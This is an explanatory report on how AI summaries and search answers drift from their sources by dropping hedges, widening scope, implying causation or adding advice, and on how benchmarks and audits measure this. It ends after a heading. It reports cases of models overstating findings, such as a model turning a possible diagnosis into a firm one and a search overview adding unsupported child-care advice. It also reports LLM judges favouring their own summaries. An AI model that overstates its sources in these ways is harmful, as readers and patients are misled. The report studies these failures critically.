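# Drift from evidence to recommendation in AI summaries and answers: why it happens and how it is measured

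## How a reported finding turns into advice

AI systems now summarise research papers, medical records and news for a very large number of people, and many look up sources before answering questions. Most use large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a given text. Their writing is usually fluent and on topic, but it often goes further than the text it is based on. For example, a result from one group of patients becomes a fact about patients in general, "may" becomes "is", or a finding becomes advice. In this report, *drift* means this kind of change, and *source* means the text that a summary or answer should rest on.

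Drift is easy to miss because each step is small. Take an invented abstract, of the sort that a medical journal might print:

> Among 240 adults aged 65 and over followed for eight weeks, those who walked after dinner reported 18 more minutes of sleep a night (95% CI 2 to 34). Walking may be linked to longer sleep.

In this example, we assume the participants decided for themselves whether to walk and estimated their own sleep. The figures in brackets are a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that are plausible given the data. It runs from two minutes, too little to notice, to more than half an hour.

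In one sentence, the finding is that walking after dinner may have been linked to longer sleep in 240 older adults. Five edits turn that sentence into advice, and each changes one thing.

| What changes | The sentence after the change |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | In older adults, walking after dinner may have been linked to longer sleep. |
| Tense | In older adults, walking after dinner may be linked to longer sleep. |
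| Certainty | In older adults, walking after dinner is linked to longer sleep. |
| Causation | Walking after dinner makes older adults sleep longer. |
| Advice | Older adults should walk after dinner. |

Every line of the table is a *strengthened claim*, which means it addresses the same matter as the source but is broader, more certain, more causal or more directive. The invented researchers had already strengthened their finding somewhat. Their closing sentence is about walking in general, in the present tense, and only the word "may" qualifies it.

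### What each edit would need

When a summary omits that the result came from 240 people, it turns a finding about a sample into a claim about everyone over 65, including people in care homes and people who can barely walk. To support that claim, researchers would need participants who resemble older adults in general, or several studies in different places that agree.

The change of tense extends the result from a particular sample to the present, as Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) point out in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They count present-tense, generic and action-guiding wording as separate ways of widening a finding. Eight weeks of data don't show whether the difference lasts into the sixth month, so this edit would need longer follow-up and repeat studies. The sentence is also becoming a *generic statement*, a present-tense claim about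 a whole category with no quantity attached. Peters and Chin-Yee's example is "children like sweets", which could mean some children, most of them or all.

The next word to be dropped is "may", which is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make them fuzzier or less fuzzy. They also asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for how sure an AI system sounded when it used various phrases. Across the English phrases, from the most doubtful to the firmest, the bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average. A hedge therefore leaves readers with a range of confidence, and changing "may be" to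 "is" removes most of that range.

"Is linked" seems too strong for the evening-walk study. Its interval excludes zero, but that interval accounts for chance, not for the possibility that walkers guessed what the study was about and remembered sleeping better than they did. Stating the link without a hedge would take a larger sample and a device that measures sleep.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a real chest X-ray report to show why losing a hedge can matter. The radiologist had written that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, possibly explained some extra space behind the breastbone, and had also listed other diagnoses. Qwen3 8B, a small language model, dropped the hedge when it paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might begin treatment too early.

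People who walk after dinner are probably fitter to begin with, and fitter people may sleep better whether they walk or not, so a link between walking and sleep may not mean that walking improves sleep. Researchers usually address this with a randomised trial, which assigns people at random to walk or not.

### Why advice differs in kind

Even if someone ran that trial with thousands of participants, sleep monitors and a year of follow-up, and it confirmed that walking after dinner makes older adults sleep 18 minutes longer, it would not follow that they should walk after dinner. Some of them would fall on dark pavements. A morning walk might work just as well. Plenty of people would reasonably choose an evening with their family over 18 more minutes of sleep. More data on walking and sleep cannot settle these matters. Surveys can show what older people prefer, but someone still has to weigh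 the extra sleep against the risk of broken hips.

Medicine uses a procedure called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to move from evidence to recommendations. A group of clinicians, methodologists and guideline developers began working on it in 2000. Its defining feature is that users judge the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

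The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines *certainty of evidence*, or quality of evidence, as how far "we are confident that an estimate of the effect is correct". Reviewers grade it high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias (studies with dull results tend to go unpublished) and indirectness, which arises when a study measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters or covered somewhat different people. For instance, the evidence from eight observational studies of early against late treatment of influenza fell from low to very low because their analyses did not adjust for factors such as age and vaccination.

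*Strength of recommendation* is how confident a guideline panel is that a treatment's good effects outweigh its bad ones across the patients it has in mind. A recommendation is a statement that someone should do, consider or avoid something, and it can be strong or weak. Certainty of evidence is only one of four factors that decide its strength. The others are the balance of good and bad effects, the cost, and how sure the panel is about what patients value and how much patients differ.

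The strength of a recommendation does not always match the quality of the evidence behind it. High-quality trials show that people who have had a first deep-vein clot with no obvious cause can lower their risk of another by staying on the blood thinner warfarin. But warfarin is inconvenient and raises the risk of bleeding, and patients differ over whether the benefit is worth it, so Schünemann and colleagues think a panel should make only a weak recommendation. By contrast, nobody has run a trial comparing rapid with delayed antibiotics for severe infection, and the observational evidence is of low quality. A panel would still very likely make a strong recommendation for rapid treatment, because the benefits so clearly outweigh the downsides.

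A panel would probably rate the certainty of the evidence for the evening walk as low or very low, because the study is observational, the participants reported their own sleep, and the interval is wide. In *Core GRADE 7*, a recent restatement of the method, Guyatt (2025) has panels choose at the outset the smallest difference that patients would regard as important. If that is 15 minutes, an interval of 2 to 34 minutes includes both unimportant and important differences, so the study doesn't settle whether the walk is worthwhile. Guyatt also holds that low certainty should lead to a weak, or "conditional", recommendation in all but special circumstances. A walk is cheap and mostly harmless, so a panel might still suggest it to people who like the idea. A flat "should" is stronger than that, because many readers would take it as a strong recommendation, one that most people in the situation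 would want to follow.

Schünemann and colleagues also argue that systematic reviewers, who gather and assess the research on a question, should normally stop once they have rated the evidence and leave recommendations to a guideline panel. Summarising a paper is much closer to the reviewer's job than to the panel's. When "should" appears in a machine-written summary of a single abstract, it usually isn't based on any weighing of harms, costs or preferences.

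Schünemann and colleagues still encourage panels to make recommendations, with qualifications, even when the evidence is poor. They quote the US Preventive Services Task Force: "Decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence."

### Faithful, true, calibrated

*Faithfulness* means that the source supports the claims in a summary. For answers, the usual word is *groundedness*. *Factuality* means that the claims are true, whether or not the source supports them. If the journal had misprinted 8 minutes as 18, a summary that repeated the 18 would be faithful to the source but false.

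The opposite case appears in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues. They had several models summarize a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summary, which had other faults, correctly placed the election in 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether such additions are acceptable, but were willing to accept true ones that improved the summary. "Hallucination" covers both failures, though some surveys, such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), now separate factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination.

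Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. Let *a* be an answer, *c* any single claim in it, and *R* the reference text. Write *R* ⊨ *c* when *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when *R* contradicts it. Each test returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

- y_faith = 1 if *a* contains some *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
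- y_fact = 1 if *a* contains some *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c* holds, or which is a specific factual claim and untrue.

A true addition such as "2016" scores 1 on the faithfulness test and 0 on the factual test. The sentence "Walking after dinner makes older adults sleep longer" also scores 1 for faithfulness, because the abstract does not support it. But the abstract does not contradict it either, and Valjakka and colleagues have dates, names and numbers in mind when they refer to specific claims. A strengthened claim can therefore pass the factual test simply because nobody has shown it to be false.

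Faithfulness is based on *entailment*. In the strict sense, text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A must also accept B. Researchers who build programs to detect entailment have used a looser definition. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which reports on a competition between such programs, counts A as entailing B when people who read A would normally conclude that B is very probably true. Many people who read the evening-walk abstract would infer that walking helps older adults sleep, so under the looser definition that claim can count as entailed even though it has drifted from the evidence.

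A system is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still drift from its source. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to the claim that evening walks lengthen sleep, and nine in ten of its claims at that level are correct. If an abstract says that evening walks "may lengthen" sleep and the model's summary says that they "lengthen" it, the summary has drifted. Belem and colleagues treat *expressed certainty*, how sure a text sounds, as separate from both factuality and calibration. A model's wording can also be a poor guide to its internal state. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than the hedges in their answers, and the percentages they stated outright were the worst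 calibrated.

### Where the wording comes from

To summarise a text, a language model takes in the document and an instruction as a single input, then produces the summary one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible continuation is, given the document, the instruction and the summary so far, then selects one and appends it. No separate step compares the finished sentence with the document unless a developer adds one. The document strongly affects these probabilities, but so does everything the model learned in training, including how health pages and news stories usually sound. After "Walking after dinner", both "may be linked to" and "improves" are natural continuations.

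Training on summaries can make this worse. According to Maynez and colleagues, most summarisation systems in 2020 learned to maximise the probability of each word in a human-written reference summary, an objective that does not necessarily reward faithfulness. The reference summaries they used were the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contained true details missing from the rest of the article. A model that imitated those sentences well would learn to add details that were not in the text it was summarising.

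A question-answering system searches for relevant text before the model writes. Given "Does walking help older people sleep?", it searches a collection, perhaps the web or a hospital's guidelines, for the passages that best match the question, a step called *retrieval*. The system then adds those passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, often with citations. Retrieval creates more opportunities for drift, because the search may return only the last sentence of the abstract, without the 240 people or the eight weeks. People also often ask for advice. The abstract doesn't answer "Should my mother walk after dinner?", so any system that gives a yes or no has taken the missing judgements from somewhere else.

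### Four views and where they part

Researchers disagree about whether drift is a distinct kind of error. Some treat it as unsupported content like any other, so they expect a good *support check* (any method that decides whether a source or citation supports a claim) to catch "makes older adults sleep longer" just as it would catch an invented name. Others think this is too hopeful, because a strengthened claim keeps the source's topic and most of its words. They argue that drift needs its own measures of scope, tense, certainty, causal strength and advice.

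Both views take the source as the standard. Some critics think that standard is too weak, because a faithful summary of a bad study still misleads. They would judge the output against the wider evidence and its certainty. Defenders of generalising and advising think the standard is too strict, because people mostly ask questions to learn what to think or do, and an answer that never goes beyond the study's sample is of little use to them. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generalisations are essential to science when the evidence warrants them, and that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. But where a user has asked only for a summary, they count any broadening as a fault.

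Experiments can address some of the disagreement. Researchers can test whether existing checks of whether a source supports a claim detect a change from "may" to "is", and whether models overstate findings more than human writers do with the same material. They can also look for the causes, in training or elsewhere, and test whether an instruction to be accurate helps. It is less clear what experiment could decide how far an answer should be allowed to go beyond its source when the person asking wants advice.

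## Drift is unsupported content: checking summaries against their source

Most people who test AI summaries check whether the source supports each claim and count any unsupported claim as a fault, without looking for drift in particular.

One argument for this view is that a source does not entail a strengthened version of its claims. Someone can believe every word of the evening-walk abstract and still doubt that walking makes older adults sleep longer. The abstract does not entail advice either, for the same reason. A perfect entailment test would therefore reject "is linked", "makes" and "should" without any definition of certainty, causation or advice. It would accept "may be linked" for older adults in general, because the researchers already made that claim in their closing sentence. People who hold this view think that is the right result, since any fault lies with the abstract.

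Using a single category also reduces disagreement between annotators. "Older adults should walk after dinner" combines several kinds of drift, so two careful annotators might well classify it differently if they had to choose one kind. With a single category, they only need to agree that the abstract does not support it.

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the same check to choose between candidate summaries and to reward a model during training. If drift is simply unsupported content, a better check should reduce it along with other unsupported claims.

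But the logical argument assumes a perfect test, and nobody has one. Real checks only estimate entailment, often in its looser sense.

### Counting supported claims

The basic measure, the *support score*, is a fraction:

support score = supported claims ÷ all claims

To calculate it, a program or a person first splits the summary into short claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "they" with "older adults". The next step is to compare each claim with the source. Suppose a model summarised the evening-walk abstract like this:

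> The study followed 240 adults aged 65 and over for eight weeks. Those who walked after dinner reported 18 more minutes of sleep a night. Evening walks make older adults sleep longer, so they should take one after dinner.

| Claim | Does the abstract support it? |
| --- | --- |
| The study covered 240 adults. | Yes |
| The participants were aged 65 and over. | Yes |
| The study lasted eight weeks. | Yes |
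| Participants who walked after dinner reported 18 more minutes of sleep a night. | Yes |
| Evening walks make older adults sleep longer. | No |
| Older adults should walk after dinner. | No |

The abstract supports four of the six claims, so the score is 0.67. By design, the score would be the same if the model had wrongly placed the study in Norway instead of claiming that walks make people sleep longer.

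The score depends on how someone splits the text into claims. Counting the first sentence as one claim gives two out of four, or 0.5. If the summary also gave both ends of the confidence interval, the score would be six out of eight, or 0.75, although the advice would still be there. Splitting can also introduce drift. If the program rewrites the fourth claim as "People who walk after dinner sleep 18 minutes longer", it removes the participants and the word "reported", and the summary loses a point for the program's mistake.

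Some methods discard claims before counting. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI summaries using four claim-based methods. One of them, VeriScore, leaves out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements as unverifiable. If it treated "Older adults should walk after dinner" as an opinion, the example would score four out of five, and the biggest change would not affect the score.

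Other evaluators fail the whole summary if it contains even one unsupported claim. Extra true details can't make up for unsupported advice under this rule, but longer summaries fail more often. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being supported by the source, a summary with 5 claims would pass 90% of the time and one with 20 claims only 67%.

### Deciding whether the source supports a claim

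For several years the standard tool was an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first entails the second. Given the source and a claim, it estimates the probability that the source entails the claim. In Harary and colleagues' version, a claim passes if that probability is above 0.5.

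Early entailment models learned from pairs of short texts and coped badly with long documents. SummaC, a method from 2022, worked around this by comparing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. In its simplest form, it keeps the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*)

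Here *n* is the number of sentences in the summary. The evening-walk abstract has two sentences. Suppose a summary also has two, and the model produces these invented probabilities:

| Summary sentence | Against the abstract's first sentence | Against its second | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older adults who walked after dinner reported more sleep. | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Evening walks make older adults sleep longer. | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

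The score is the average of 0.95 and 0.40, or about 0.68. The method catches the drift only if the second value is low. If the model relied mainly on shared words, it might produce 0.90 instead of 0.40, and the summary would score about 0.93.

Comparing single sentences also misses support that is spread over several of them. AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer passages of the source, and was trained on data from seven kinds of language task. MiniCheck (2024) was trained on examples written by GPT-4 in which a claim combines facts from different sentences. It is still in use, and Harary and colleagues treated it as the strongest existing model of its size.

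A different approach, now mostly of historical interest, was to generate questions. QAGS (2020) works in three steps:

1. One model picks out names, numbers and noun phrases in the summary and writes questions to which they are the answers.
2. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The program measures how many words the two answers share and averages the result over all the questions.

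QuestEval (2021) adds questions written from the source, to check whether the summary leaves out anything important. These methods are suited to catching wrong names and numbers, but they can miss an unsupported causal claim. For example, from the summary sentence "Evening walks make older adults sleep longer", a program might generate the question "What makes older adults sleep longer?" A model using the abstract to answer it would probably produce "walking", which matches the summary because the question already assumes the causal claim.

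The main method today is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. A developer gives it the source, the summary and instructions, and it returns a label, sometimes with reasons. The same kind of model can also split the summary into claims. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both splitting and judging in all four of their claim-based methods, even those that originally relied on other models.

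AI judges can be biased towards their own writing. Liu and colleagues had five models score human and AI summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Human summaries beat Claude's by an average of 0.49 points without each model's scores for its own work, but by 0.26 with those scores included. The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators about which of two summaries was more faithful only 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the judge.

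One way to improve a judge is to show it how people have judged other responses to the same source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) does this with FaithJudge, whose input includes a few annotated responses from other models. If annotators had marked "walking improves sleep" as unsupported in one summary of the abstract, the judge could apply that decision to the next summary. But people must first annotate several summaries of every source.

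Small entailment models remain useful where speed matters. Harary and colleagues trained one to check a summary while a language model is still writing it. They count an unfinished sentence as entailed if some sensible ending would make it a sentence that the source entails. After "Walking after dinner", such a check could make "improves" a less likely next word, because no natural ending would then make the sentence one that the abstract entails. With this kind of guidance, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) wrote summaries as faithful as those of an unguided 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. This result makes it attractive to treat all unsupported content alike, but it covers faithfulness in general, so we cannot tell from it how much drift the guidance prevented.

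### Where the human labels come from

Researchers validate a support check by comparing its verdicts with people's. There are two common ways to build a test set for this, and Harary and colleagues used one test set of each kind. For RAGTruth, annotators read summaries and answers written by language models and marked the exact words that the source did not support. For SummEdits, a language model made small changes to faithful summaries, such as swapping a name, replacing a word or adding a "not". Annotators then decided whether each changed summary was still consistent with the source.

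Planted errors seem easier to find than naturally occurring ones. On unfinished sentences from SummEdits, where the errors were planted, MiniCheck had an F1 score of 73 out of 100 at detecting unfaithful text. F1 is high only when a check catches most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. On RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally, MiniCheck scored 33 and Harary and colleagues' own model scored 48. Part of the difference may come from how the sets were balanced. Harary and colleagues gave the SummEdits test equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent examples, and a high F1 is harder to reach when errors are rare.

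Annotators may disagree, as researchers do, about whether to accept true background that the source leaves out. They may also disagree about how much inference to allow. For example, a summary might call the evening walkers "retired", which is probably true of most people over 65, but the abstract doesn't mention work. Drift raises the same difficulty, because an annotator who applies the looser sense of entailment may accept "walking helps older adults sleep" as what the researchers evidently meant.

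Agreement figures can overstate how consistently people judge faithfulness. Liu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.78 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But only 167 of their 787 candidate annotators passed a test that compared their ratings with an expert's, and Liu and colleagues later excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from the other annotators'. The annotators also rated whole summaries, so the figures don't show whether they would have objected to the same sentences.

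### FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard

Two public benchmarks test how well models keep to a document that the user supplies. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One document describes a French hospital's study of the correlation between having a baby after 40 and complications, and the user asks for a summary of the outcomes. A strict judge should fail the whole answer if it presents that correlation as cause and effect.

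*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as accurate only if every claim in it either has support in the prompt or needs none. The exception is reasonable for remarks such as "Here is a summary", but a judge might also apply it to advice. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, assess each answer, and the benchmark averages their results. The judges also fail answers that avoid the question. For example, a long report on energy might fully support the sentence "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too", but the sentence is useless as a summary of the report's main points.

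Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The counts below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report. People rated 252 of the answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 20 | 29 |
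| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current version) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (current version) | 46 | 69 |

The current judges catch many more faults than the old ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed half of them. GPT-5 caught two-thirds but wrongly failed more than a quarter of the good answers. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either current judge. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a score that gives good and faulty answers equal weight. They do not report which kinds of fault the judges missed, so it is unclear whether drift was among them.

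The change of judges also makes old and new scores hard to compare. In December 2024, the leading model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. A year later, under the stricter judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%. The judges may have wrongly failed some of the remaining quarter of answers. In the comparison with human ratings, GPT-5, acting as a judge, passed 64% of the answers, while people passed 79%.

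The other benchmark belongs to Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. It has ranked models since 2023 and relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 because the top models' scores had become too close to tell apart. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals. Vectara's prompt limits each summary to a fifth of the passage's length. It also tells models to use only the passage, infer nothing and maintain its tone, so changing "may" to "is" clearly breaks the instructions.

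Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that do. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate but publishes how often each model refuses, so that readers can see if a model is avoiding difficult articles. Because HHEM scores the whole summary at once, one overstated sentence among ten sound ones may not bring the score below 0.5. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, present FaithJudge as more effective than the original leaderboard's method.

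At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for long and complex articles. Newer models have since replaced most of those on both lists.

A model's pass rate therefore depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3 Pro passed 86% of the time on Vectara's articles and 69% on FACTS Grounding. Answers on FACTS Grounding are longer, so they contain more claims that could fail, and unhelpful answers also count as failures. Neither benchmark has a separate published figure for drift, so a model could improve on both by inventing fewer details while still overstating just as many findings.

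### Whether people write more faithful summaries

By 2023, some researchers thought that language models had nearly solved summarisation. Pu and colleagues found that people preferred AI summaries to those written by people, and concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. Others reported that AI summaries were more consistent with their sources than human summaries were.

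Liu and colleagues dispute this. They compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material ranged from Chinese web novels to European Union laws in 24 languages. Annotators saw each source with all six summaries, unlabelled, and scored every summary for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness. Across 1,820 sources, they rated the human summaries more faithful and more informative than those of every model, but rated GPT's and Claude's more coherent. Liu and colleagues think earlier studies favoured the models because they asked only which summary people preferred, and people can prefer a fluent summary even when it leaves out content.

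They also ran their four claim-based methods on 11,499 sources. In the main test, a claim counted as supported if either the source or a web page backed it up, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. A second test allowed only the source as evidence, which makes it the closer match to the support score. It gave these results:

| Material | Human summaries | Range for the five models |
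| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 |
| Research papers, retold as news | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 |
| News events covered by several articles | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 |
| Scientific talks | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 |

The human writers did better on four of the five kinds of material. The exception was research news, the kind closest to the evening-walk abstract, where every model had a larger share of supported claims than the human writers.

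Liu and colleagues argue that this result is misleading because science writers add accurate background that isn't in the paper, and a source-only test penalises them for it. When the researchers allowed web evidence again, the human score recovered. This explanation is plausible, but allowing web evidence can also let drift go undetected. Plenty of health pages state flatly that evening walks improve sleep, so a news story that strengthened the abstract in that way could pass if a search found one of them. The recovery therefore doesn't show how much of the added content was accurate background and how much was overstatement repeated on other websites.

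For a subset of 24 research papers, the annotators rated the human news stories 0.37 points more faithful than the average AI summary, and LLM judges also favoured the human stories across the full set. Yet human stories scored worse than AI summaries in the claim-by-claim count. The annotators may not have regarded true background as unfaithful, or they may have missed some additions while comparing six summaries with a long technical paper.

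Reference summaries in public datasets vary in quality and may have been in the models' training data, so Liu and colleagues paid people to write 120 new summaries without AI help. With these summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five kinds of material. Using GPT-5.4 to check claims may have favored GPT-5.4's own summaries, but such a bias would shrink the human lead, so it can't explain it.

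The absolute figures are harder to interpret. If only 78% of a model's claims had support, a summary with ten independent claims would be free of unsupported content about 8% of the time. Yet on Vectara's leaderboard, most leading models produce summaries that pass for well over 80% of articles. The models and documents differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The methods must have very different thresholds for support, or at least one of them makes many mistakes.

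Liu and colleagues also asked the five models to write an abstract for the team's own paper, which was not yet public, and listed eight errors in the results. Claude named the wrong measure of annotator agreement and reported eight language metrics instead of seven. GPT reversed a finding about which model came closest to human writers. None of the eight errors involved dropping a hedge, presenting a link as a cause or giving advice. The support scores suggest that a fifth to a quarter of the models' claims go beyond their sources, but they don't measure how many of those claims are drift.

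## Checking answers against the sources they cite

When someone asks a model to summarise a document, the source is fixed in advance. A question-answering system chooses its own sources and usually puts citations after its statements. A checker therefore has to confirm that the cited page supports the statement, since support from another page the system read is not enough.

Researchers call a source's support for a statement *attribution*. Under a widely used definition from Rashkin and colleagues, a statement is attributable to a source if a reader would agree that "according to this source, the claim holds". Like faithfulness, attribution does not depend on whether the statement is true.

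Putting "according to this study" in front of a claim makes drift easier to spot. "Walking after dinner makes older adults sleep longer" sounds like an ordinary line from a health page, but with those words in front, it is a false report of what the researchers wrote. Adding them to "older adults should walk after dinner" exposes the advice too, because the abstract contains no recommendation.

### Citation recall and citation precision

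Two fractions turn attribution into a score for a whole answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose someone asks whether walking helps older people sleep. The system finds the evening-walk abstract and a page from a sleep charity, invented for this example, that recommends a cool, dark bedroom and doesn't mention walking. It then writes four statements.

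| Statement | Cited sources | Full support? | Citations that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One study followed 240 adults aged 65 and over for eight weeks. | Abstract | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Those who walked after dinner reported 18 more minutes of sleep a night. | Abstract, charity | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Evening walks make older adults sleep longer. | Abstract, charity | No | 0 of 2 |
| Older adults should walk after dinner. | None | No | None to count |

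Recall is two out of four, or 0.5, and precision is two out of five, or 0.4. The advice lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, because it has no citation. If the system had cited the abstract for it, precision would have fallen to 0.33. A system can therefore keep its precision higher by not citing a source for its advice.

The phrase "help to support" is also open to interpretation. The abstract reports a link between walking and sleep, so a lenient judge might decide that it helps to support the third statement. Precision would then rise to 0.6, even though the answer would still contain the overstated sentence.

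An invented claim and a strengthened one count as the same failure in both fractions, as they do in the support score for summaries. Whether we can learn anything about drift from an audit of a real product depends on the instructions its judge received.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the short answers Google shows above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims. It compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

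| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page supports the claim directly. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it, but only in broader or less precise terms. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it. | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as inconsistent, which gives a rate of 11.0%. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those sites supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

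This audit could easily miss drift. Its instructions for extracting claims exclude advice, recommendations to the reader, and anything generic or speculative. "Older adults should walk after dinner" would therefore never reach the judge, and "Evening walks make older adults sleep longer" might also be excluded as too generic.

A strengthened claim that did reach the judge could well be labeled "vague", which counts as consistent. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m., and the audit passed this claim even though none of the cited pages gave an end time for that year. One page gave 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another said that the show usually lasts about three and a half hours. The 10:30 end time was a reasonable guess for 2026, but the overview presented it as scheduled.

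The judge's instructions included an example in which a page saying that Apple's latest phone has "several hardware upgrades" gives vague support to the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera. Counting every vaguely supported claim as a fault would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%, although many of those claims may be fair inferences.

Two annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and after settling their differences they agreed with 98. But they used the same definitions as Grok, under which "vague" covers support that a reader has to infer. Their agreement is good evidence that Grok followed the definitions, but not that drift can be detected with them. There were also few chances for drift to appear, since just over half of the searches were about sport and only 0.5% were about health.

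In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) looked only at health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' marking criteria. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers used HallOumi, a small model trained to check whether documents support a statement, to compare each statement with the pages cited for it.

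HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, while HallOumi classified 54% as supported. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this difference and estimated that 56.7% of the scored statements were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Another 4,996 statements made factual claims without a citation. Citation recall counts these as failures, so it would be about 40% using the corrected figure.

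This audit does include advice. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages. But HallOumi returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so the results don't show how many of the failures were additions like this one and how many overstated something in the cited pages.

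The audit by Xu and colleagues found problems with 11% of claims, while the one by Agnoli and colleagues found problems with about 43% of cited statements, even after the correction. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and that the choice of judge affected the results.

Harder questions probably explain only part of the gap. In one audit, support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most demanding. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, because health had the highest share of consistent claims among the 19 categories in the other audit, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

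The rules for counting seem to matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the citation was attached to a different sentence. They also accepted vague support and excluded advice. Each of these choices raises the pass rate, the last two by leaving drift uncounted.

### Medical answers

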